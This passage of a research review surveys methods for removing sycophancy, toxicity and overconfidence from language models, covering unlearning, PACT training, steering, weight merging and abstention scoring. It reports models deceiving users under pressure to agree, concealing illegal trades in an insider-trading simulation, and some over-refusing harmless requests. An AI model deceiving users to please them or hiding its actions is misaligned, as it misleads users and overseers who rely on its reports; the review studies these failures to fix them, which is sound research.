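| Toward the neutral answer | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 54.8% | 74.8% |
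| PACT | 2.5% | 1.0% | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 81.4% | 93.6% |

### What suppression left behind

NPO only makes the deceptive reply less likely, so the result depends on what the model would otherwise say. NPO worked fairly well on QwQ. Of 25 NPO answers that a simple text-matching program had flagged, the judge found that 20 had dropped the false claim but kept the flattery. One told the user that their intuition was "so close to the truth!"

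R1-Distill still deceived on a quarter of the questions. In a separate sample of 40 questions per model, NPO raised the number of true answers QwQ gave under pressure from 11 to 31, but lowered R1-Distill's from 18 to 11. Training R1-Distill toward its own neutral answers raised its number to 29, so it was often able to produce the right answer. NPO had trained it away from particular replies without giving it a target answer.

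The comparison is a little unfair to NPO. With its usual settings, which suit much shorter replies, the forgetting part of the loss had almost no effect after the first 50 of 500 training steps. Tang and Khanna tried other settings, and the best one for QwQ cut deception to 0.3%, but it made R1-Distill write fluent nonsense about correcting its own corrections. A finer search might find a better setting for R1-Distill, but a developer would have to find a suitable one for each model.

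Other suppression methods did no better. A method derived from RMU made both models incoherent in the main tests. Another, which alters the model's internal state, increased the share of QwQ's answers flagged by the matching program from 72.0% to 87.1%.

### Honest answers without attention to context

The obvious training target is the answer the model itself gives in a neutral context. Training presents the same question with pressure added and makes the model's neutral reasoning and answer more likely. This nearly eliminated deception in both models and hardly changed their scores on mathematics and general knowledge.

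The training also made the models ignore legitimate instructions. Tang and Khanna gave each model 30 harmless secrets to keep, such as plans for a surprise party, and after the training each kept only two. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but after the training it obeyed it only 20% of the time. Its reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in 34% of cases, down from 99.8%.

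Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The model had written the neutral answers without seeing any pressure, so training on them taught it to reason as if the pressure were absent. It then reasoned as if other system prompts were absent too. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge miss the damage because they don't include a system prompt.

### Noticing the pressure and declining it

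Their own method, PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training), changes the target. It begins the model's reasoning with a short passage that acknowledges the instruction to agree and the user's suggestion, then resolves to answer on the merits. The model's own neutral reasoning and answer follow. PACT also has a retain set of legitimate system prompts, covering formats, roles and secrets, with the original model's responses to them. In simplified form, the loss is

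L = −log p(a, t, y | x, c) − log p(r | s)

where x is the question, c the context that applies pressure, a the acknowledgment, t the neutral reasoning and y the neutral answer. In the second term, s is a legitimate task and r the original response to it.

PACT removed about as much deception as training on the neutral answers alone, and the models still kept secrets and followed instructions. It needed both the retain set and the acknowledgment. Without the retain set, QwQ kept 9 secrets and R1-Distill kept 6. Without the acknowledgment, the models kept most secrets, but they usually didn't mention the user in their reasoning.

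The models generated the target answers themselves, so this training mostly taught them to use answers they could already give. Training on correct answers from a reference list, with no reasoning attached, also reduced deception but taught the models to skip their reasoning. Scores on a mathematics test fell from 94% to 37% for QwQ and to 76% for R1-Distill.

PACT also changed how the models responded to suggestions on questions they couldn't answer. On these questions, the original QwQ accepted 58% of false suggestions and 82% of correct ones. After PACT, it accepted 4% and 30%, respectively. Deferring less protects the model from false claims, but it also makes the model reject some good corrections, and it doesn't by itself teach the model to say "I don't know".

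### How far the repair reaches

The original deception rates are so high partly because the system prompt told the models to agree. Without that instruction, QwQ gave in on 8.8% of questions and R1-Distill on 16.9%. To test whether the repair carried over to prompts without the instruction, Tang and Khanna used the models trained only on neutral answers, which share PACT's target answers. The rates fell to 0.0% and 3.9%. After NPO they were 3.4% and 18.5%, so suppression again helped QwQ but not R1-Distill.

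The repair was less complete for other kinds of deception. In new MASK cases that involved misstating facts while playing a role, the rate of lying fell by about half, from 44% to 21% for QwQ and from 35% to 18% for R1-Distill. In a simulation of insider trading, some of the trained models made fewer illegal trades, but none became less likely to conceal a trade it had made. A developer would probably need separate examples of concealment.

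The removed habit also returns after brief retraining on deceptive examples, even examples about other questions. Further training on honest answers did not bring it back. Measurements of the models' internal states suggest why the habit returns. After training on neutral answers, the models still detected the pressure, but their later layers counteracted its effect, and a little further training could undo that counteraction. Tang and Khanna made the change more durable by simulating such retraining. This durability matters most for open-weight models, but the models trained this way made even less use of legitimate context.

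### An apparent success for suppression

Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* that a form of NPO greatly reduced sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic and collected its replies to 400 prompts. The forget set paired each prompt, without that instruction, with the sycophantic reply, so the model learned to avoid such replies in ordinary conversation.

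They noticed that the opening words of these replies, such as "You are absolutely right!", had too much influence on training. A model could achieve a low loss by dropping the opening and then agreeing anyway, so they gave the first 15 tokens at most a tenth of the weight of later tokens.

The table shows how often two models agreed with the user before and after this training. Users revealed their views in a short self-description, and most of the opinion questions have no correct answer. Random answers would match the user's view 50% of the time on language research and politics, and about 36% on philosophy.

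| Test | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on language research | 98.6% | 50.4% | 96.2% | 72.8% |
| Political opinions | 77.7% | 53.4% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Philosophical opinions, absent from training | 94.8% | 43.2% | 97.1% | 83.7% |
| Following a wrong factual suggestion | 41.0% | 38.7% | 63.6% | 56.5% |
| Following a correct factual suggestion | 92.9% | 92.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% |

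Sycophancy on opinion questions fell sharply for Llama and much less for Qwen. Both models improved only slightly on factual questions, though they still accepted correct suggestions. Ling and colleagues had other models judge short stories, which preferred the retrained Llama's stories to the original's 88% of the time. The researchers don't claim that reduced sycophancy caused this improvement.

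These results conflict less with Tang and Khanna's than they first appear to, because the method gives the model a target as well as suppressing sycophancy. Its retain set consists of replies the model wrote when told not to be sycophantic, and training makes those replies more likely. Ling and colleagues did not test the method without this retain set, so their results don't show how much suppression could do alone.

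The two groups also measured different things. Tang and Khanna tested mostly facts, and a model can stop echoing a user's politics without becoming much better at rejecting a false claim. In both studies, the effect of ordinary NPO depended heavily on the model. In Ling and colleagues' tests, it reduced average agreement on the opinion questions from 90% to 64% for Llama, but only from 91% to 88% for Qwen.

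Studies disagree about how well training on good examples works. Ling and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 400 non-sycophantic replies written by GPT-4o. This reduced agreement less than their own method did for both models, and less than ordinary NPO did for Llama. Tang and Khanna, however, found that training on good answers worked better than NPO. The source of the answers may explain some of the difference, since Tang and Khanna's best targets came from the model itself. Neither study shows that suppressing bad answers is always worse than training on good ones. Ling and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so it is unclear how long their improvement would last.

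### When toxic text makes a model easier to repair

If a habit came from bad text, leaving that text out of pretraining might prevent it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on toxicity. They trained models with about a billion weights on the same clean web text and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then applied several treatments and scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100 with an automatic tool.

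| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering, a form of suppression, shifts the model's internal state away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text.

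Without treatment, the model whose training data included forum posts was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, but this doesn't explain the forum-trained model's lower toxicity. With weak steering, that model was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and its predictions worsened less.

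Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1 in the model's internal state. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means that it shares a direction with another. If toxicity overlaps with harmless concepts, steering away from it disturbs them too. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as a rare feature became more common in the training data. The larger models that had read forum posts also made it easier to tell toxic from harmless text by looking at their internal states.

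With steering, the benefit of adding toxic text peaked at 10% and shrank beyond that. The best amount may differ in larger models. A developer who published the base model untreated would also be releasing a more toxic model.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also questioned whether filtering is enough. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both studies found that, after the same safety training, models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the *Safety Pretraining* models. The filtered models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behavior could still make them misbehave.

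### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering produced lasting ignorance of hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can build strong safeguards against hazardous knowledge but not against propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request. Hazardous knowledge is precise, and a model can learn it only from a small part of the training text. A propensity does not require precise information, and a model may need to understand it in order to avoid it.

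The toxicity scores fit this idea. The model trained only on clean web text still scored 41.4, so its toxicity did not depend on forum posts. Even careful filters miss some abuse. A model can also use ordinary words to continue an abusive prompt in the same style, but it can't as easily produce a laboratory protocol that was missing from its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues present the idea as speculation, and the evidence comes from studies that used different models, filters and tests. Filtering also had some effect in the toxicity experiment, where the clean model was less toxic until the researchers treated it. A stronger test would filter both a body of knowledge and a propensity out of the same training text, then apply the same attacks to each.

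Some failures also don't fit neatly into either knowledge or propensities. Data poisoning, for example, produces a propensity, but removing the planted examples before training would prevent it. The most important factor is probably whether a small, identifiable set of documents teaches the failure. This is usually the case for knowledge but not for propensities, which would explain why the hypothesis fits most of the evidence.

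### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that telling a model what not to do works better than training it on positive preferences. Its objection to human ratings is reasonable but does not apply to every positive example. Nobody had to rate the neutral answers that Tang and Khanna used as targets, so raters' preference for agreement could not influence the choice.

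Good examples must still show the behavior the model lacks. In the toxicity experiment, supervised fine-tuning on general instructions lowered the clean model's score only from 41.4 to 39.3. Maini, Goyal and colleagues instead put examples specifically about harmful material into pretraining. They scored web pages for harm and filtered them, but also had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the harm. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The language model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. Other harmful pages became dialogues in which someone refuses a request and gives a reason, or articles that teach a moral lesson.

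The researchers also left some harmful passages in the training text and marked them with a special tag. This teaches the model to recognize harmful text, which would be harder with filtering alone. When generating text, the model can then favor continuations that are unlikely to lead to the tag.

Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks on a model with 1.7 billion weights from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard tests of ability, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The result is for the whole combination, so it doesn't show how much filtering contributed.

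Li, Chen and colleagues also tested labels without filtering. In one method, they marked each training passage as toxic or non-toxic, then asked the model for non-toxic text. Its toxicity score was 19.0 on the prompts in the table, compared with 41.4 for the clean model, but on another set of prompts the score fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. Labels may therefore reduce some kinds of toxic text but have little effect on others.

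Developers can combine removal with new training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text. They then trained one copy of the model for ability and a second copy on examples of the principles it should follow. The final model learned from both copies.

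## Whether models lack a sense of uncertainty or fail to use it

A sycophantic model often has the right answer and gives a wrong one to please the user. An overconfident model may have a similar fault: it could register internally that it is probably wrong and still answer as if it were sure. In that case developers might not have to teach calibration at all. The argument has three premises:

1. The model has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right.
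2. Post-training taught the model to override that signal.
3. Suppressing the override lets the signal control what the model says.

If all three are true, inflated confidence is only a learned habit, and developers could cure it by suppression without specifying a target.

### Evidence of an internal signal

The multiple-choice results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* were early evidence of a signal of uncertainty in language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report later compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

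A multiple-choice test makes the model pick an option, so it doesn't show whether the model can tell when to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for that ability in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, such as those about future events. Others come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or lack a document the model would need.

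The researchers examined each model just before it produced its first token. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. The model's preference is then the margin

Δ = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

The model leans toward answering if Δ is zero or more, and toward abstaining if it is negative. This leaning matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

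To find out how well the margin separates the two kinds of question, Nguyen and colleagues used a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a larger margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one:

AUROC = Pr(Δ_answerable > Δ_unanswerable)

The average score was 0.811, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and all 30 combinations of model and collection scored above chance. The models therefore have some information about whether a question has an answer. But they leaned toward answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

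The override argument predicts these unwarranted answers. But the models also leaned toward abstaining on 32% of the answerable held-out questions. A habit of ignoring doubt would not cause that error, which looks more like the result of an unreliable signal of uncertainty.

An unanswerable question also differs from one whose answer the model never learned. A stranger's birthday has a definite answer, and nothing in the question shows that the model never learned it. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied medical questions that do have answers. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether each of four models would answer wrongly, using only the model's internal state just before it began to answer. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86, so the internal state contains a signal of likely error here too. But some of that signal may reflect which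 kinds of question are hard rather than what the particular model has learned.

### How post-training inflates confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the answer's tokens, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. They also calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence:

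ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy in group g − average confidence in group g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. An ECE of 0.30 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
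| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Accuracy also fell, but by at most 11 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the increase.

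The chat format is partly responsible for post-trained models' overconfidence. Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as their base versions, and the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors. But removing the format eliminated between about half and 85% of the increase in confident errors after post-training. These counts suggest that the format matters at least as much as the changed weights, though Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights matter more. Either way, the overconfidence is largely learned, because the format probably has this effect only because post-training taught the models how to respond to it.

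Preference training offers a plausible mechanism. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that NPO adapts, let m be how far training has shifted the log probabilities in favor of the preferred reply over the rejected one. The loss is

L = −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and the pressure to increase m further is βσ(−βm). This pressure weakens as m grows but never reaches zero. At βm = 4, it is still about 4% of what it was at the start. If the model knows nothing that bears on either reply, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain.

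Huang and colleagues tested a version that caps m, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the preference data, an already post-trained Mistral model made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. But its ECE with the cap was 0.332, still far above the base model's 0.097. The cap prevented further damage but did not repair the damage from earlier post-training.

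Some overconfidence is already present before post-training. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models' confidence with their performance on different kinds of task. Confidence tracked performance closely in science, but on commonsense tasks the models tended to be confident where they did badly. Supervised fine-tuning left this pattern largely unchanged. The finding does not cover preference training, so it is compatible with the large increases that Huang and colleagues measured. Even so, removing the effects of post-training would leave some overconfidence behind.

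### Restoring calibration by undoing post-training

If post-training taught the override, undoing part of it should improve calibration. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this by merging the weights of base models with those of their post-trained versions. In its simplest form, the merged model is

θ = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_post

where λ is the share of the post-trained weights. (Their main method follows a curve between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, with similar results.) It requires no further training.

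A merged Llama 3.1 8B model (λ = 0.7) answered 33.0% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the post-trained model. Its expected calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model. In the Gemma 3 family, post-training raised average confidence on the same questions from about 40% to over 90%.

This is good evidence for the override argument. Removing part of the post-training eliminated most of the calibration error, even though nobody showed the merged models examples of well-calibrated answers. But as the share of base weights rises, the models follow instructions less reliably and produce more toxic text, so a developer has to balance these losses against better calibration.

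Another remedy rescales the model's confidence without changing its weights. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before converting the logits to probabilities. If an answer's logit is 4 higher than that of its only rival, the model gives it a probability of 98%. With T = 4, the probability falls to 73%, but the answer is still the more likely of the two. Developers normally need questions with known answers to choose T. *DiCal* (2026) uses the base model's confidence instead, and its calibration comes close to that of temperature scaling with known answers.

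Even when a model is well calibrated, users can't always use its confidence to decide which answers to trust. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 99% confidence and gets half of them right. Rescaling its confidence to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. To abstain well, a model has to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

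Post-training may also damage this separation. Huang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they varied. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models, but only 0.51, about chance, in post-trained models. When they resampled the confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Other signals may survive, since the classifiers in the medical experiment could detect likely errors from internal states. But a developer who relies on disagreement between answers will miss many of the most important errors.

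Merging and rescaling also act on probabilities, which most users never see. Researchers disagree about whether the confidence that models state in words is well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites one study in which post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. It cites another in which stated confidence tended to be too high, perhaps because the models imitated how people express certainty.

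### Removing the components that favor answering

Nguyen and colleagues also searched for the parts of each model that influence whether it answers or abstains. The candidates were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They gave each one an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two ways, one pushing all gates toward 1 and the other pushing them toward 0.

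Most gates followed the pressure. A component counted as favoring answers if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as favoring abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. The researchers call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which typically made up about 5% of a model's components. Those that favor answers tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favor abstention tend to act later, often too weakly to reverse the model's preference.

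When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favor answers, the models answered more often, even though these components look very much like an override that a developer could remove. Removing them flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of components at random. In one model the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.40.

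The result is surprising partly because of the label. A component counts as favoring answers if its effect on the margin is more positive on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, even if it lowers the margin on both. For example, a component that changes the margin by −0.1 on answerable questions and −1.0 on unanswerable ones counts as favoring answers, but removing it would make the model more likely to answer, especially when it should abstain. Components like this carry much of the signal that the developer wanted the model to use, so deleting them destroys that signal.

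Amplifying the components that favor abstention made the models abstain more often, but it didn't make them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. With moderate amplification, they answered 19.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but declined to answer 41.5% of the answerable ones, up from 32.0%. They made about as many mistakes as before. Even when the researchers multiplied the components' output by 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

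Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on questions labeled as answerable or unanswerable, using the contribution of each component in the circuit as input. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that used components from outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, no better than the margin. The circuit-based network also beat the margin in every test on two new collections of questions, by an average of 6.9 points.

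The network's AUROC was 0.864, and the margin's was 0.782 on the same test questions. Making a model equally more cautious on every question can't raise its AUROC, because every margin shifts by the same amount and the questions stay in the same order. The components must therefore contain information that is lost when the model adds up their contributions. But the network learned to use this information from labeled examples, which is target-based training, and suppression had not produced the same result.

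### Neurons and directions linked to hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the override in individual neurons. For each of six models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict many hallucinations. For Mistral-7B, the classifier correctly judged 78.4% of new trivia answers, compared with 61.7% for one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

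Increasing the activity of these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when a user objected, and help with harmful requests. Reducing it generally had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that makes the answer less truthful.

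That sounds like the override, but post-training does not seem to have created it. The same neurons predicted hallucinations in the base models, and in most models post-training changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Gao and colleagues also say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination and keep the model helpful.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the experiment on two smaller models. They too could predict hallucinations from a handful of neurons, but suppressing those neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Their scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop could come from the model refusing more often. In the same model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that had not been selected,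 so suppressing only the selected ones may leave the same information intact elsewhere.

The neurons may also differ between subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi (*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, 2026) trained classifiers on each of six kinds of task and tested them on the other five. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 on the original task to 0.563 on the others. Gao and colleagues had reported that their trivia classifiers also worked on biomedical questions, but those are also questions about facts. Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks included moral judgments and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer is not necessarily an invented fact, so their result may overstate how much hallucination itself varies.

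Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether the signal they had found in medical models could also be used to reduce errors. They tried changing the activity of the most informative neurons, the strongest overall pattern of activity, and the average difference between the model's internal states for wrong and right answers. None of these changes reliably controlled hallucination across 16 combinations of model and question set. An internal signal can indicate that a model is likely to be wrong without helping to produce the answer.

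Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, apply steering to character traits, including a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the calculation. A developer generates responses that show the trait and responses that do not, then subtracts the average internal states:

v = average state with the trait − average state without it

Subtracting a multiple of v while the model generates text suppresses the trait. Alternatively, a developer can add v during fine-tuning, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights, and remove v afterward.

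*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this second use on three models, mainly with vectors for sycophancy and hallucination. Earlier tests had checked only whether the models kept their abilities. The paper found that the method also changed how the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. A developer who uses it against hallucination should therefore check that the model still refuses harmful requests. The hallucination vector also represents a general tendency and has no information about which facts the model knows, so there is little reason to expect that removing it would make the model abstain on the right questions.

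### When there is no doubt to release

A model may also fail to register any doubt. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that traced some hallucinations to circuits for recognizing names. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, treats a question as one it cannot answer. Familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, activate features that turn this default off. In one case, the model seems to have invented a paper because it recognized a researcher's name and wrongly treated the researcher's work as known. Suppressing an override would not have helped, because the model's signal tracked whether the name was familiar, not whether the model knew the answer.

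This example also complicates the premise that post-training teaches models to ignore doubt. The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku is linked to its role as an assistant, which comes from post-training. Post-training can evidently encourage models to abstain in some circumstances and inflate their confidence in others.

### A usable signal without a rule

Some models can use their uncertainty without any change to their weights. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the prompt that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. By the reasoning behind Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, a model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and included a few principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

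Zong and colleagues tested this on PopQA, where every question has an answer. With the extra instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. The researchers also asked for its best guess whenever it abstained, and found that it had given 80.8% of its correct answers and withheld 63.6% of its wrong ones. When they told it only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it gave just 46.8% of its correct answers, and Llama 3 8B abstained on almost every question.

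So GPT-5 mini already had a useful sense of its uncertainty but needed a rule for how sure to be before answering, which the prompt supplied. Suppression could not have supplied it, because the right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. A doctor might want a model to abstain unless it is 95% sure, while someone writing a pub quiz might accept 60%. Even with the rule, more than a third of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers remained, and for many of those it probably had no adequate signal that it might be wrong.

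The results from the Commit-Abstain Circuit give a rough estimate of how much of the problem comes from missing information. The models' own margins led to the wrong decision on 30.8% of the test questions, and the trained network reduced this to 18.6%. The models therefore already contained the information needed to avoid about 40% of the wrong decisions. For the other 60%, either the information was missing or the network failed to find it. These proportions apply to questions that have no answer or lack the necessary context, and they could be quite different for facts a model never learned.

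Inflated confidence is partly learned and partly due to a missing ability. Merging and rescaling can undo much of the learned part, at least in the model's probabilities. To make the model abstain, a developer still has to set a threshold and often teach the model which signals to use. If the model has no internal signal of uncertainty, it must first learn to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong.

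## Training models to state uncertainty and to abstain

Most tests that developers use to evaluate models reward guessing, which makes it harder to teach a model to judge its own answers and abstain when unsure.

### Why a guess never loses

An accuracy test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. According to OpenAI, adding a search engine does not change this, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search fails.

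Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential public leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of these, SWE-bench, tests software repair and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a failed patch. In the tenth test, WildBench, a language model grades replies out of 10. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations.

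Developers use such scores to choose training data, model designs and methods, so a change that makes a model more honest can appear to make it worse. Adding one more hallucination test would do little to offset this. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strongly leaderboards affect training, but when other researchers used accuracy directly as a training reward, their models almost stopped abstaining.

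### Setting a price for mistakes

The scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use removes this incentive. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule divided by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, so a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is still positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from a guess.

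Some human exams penalize wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. Researchers who penalized language models for errors usually left the penalty out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule along with the question. They want developers to add such rules to the main existing tests instead of creating separate hallucination tests.

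How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how serious an error would be. If testers don't tell the model this threshold, t, no single level of caution suits every case. If they do, one model can do best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining otherwise. OpenAI calls this behavioral calibration. Testers can check for it by varying t, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

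Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four models in February 2026, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and with this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Same, with safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
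|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With no rule stated, the safeguard lowered accuracy in all four models, but it reduced wrong answers by much more. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though it improved the open-rubric scores every time. The gains at a penalty of 0 are less informative than the others, because abstaining has no benefit there and the researchers changed the safeguard to choose the better of the two answers.

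They also compared two older models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first comparison was therefore due to its caution rather than to a lack of knowledge.

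### What instructions can achieve

Telling a model the penalty for mistakes can improve its behavior without any training. If testers subtract a point for each mistake, GPT-5 scores 0.05 when the prompt doesn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it does. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had abstained on every question. They answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong, even though the threshold was in the prompt.

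A vaguer instruction works less predictably. When Zong and colleagues told models only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama 3 8B abstained on almost every question, but GPT-5 mini answered 29.0% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70.4%, so the instruction evidently set a very different threshold in each model. Telling the models how many points they would get for right answers, mistakes and abstentions gave more control, and asking for their confidence helped prevent needless abstention.

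Zong and colleagues also compared their full set of instructions with a simpler method, which ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and shows as many as the full instructions do, starting with the most confident. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld, so a perfect method would score 1. On average, the full instructions scored 28.7% higher than the best simple ranking, but for GPT-5 mini the ranking scored slightly higher, at 0.48 against 0.44.

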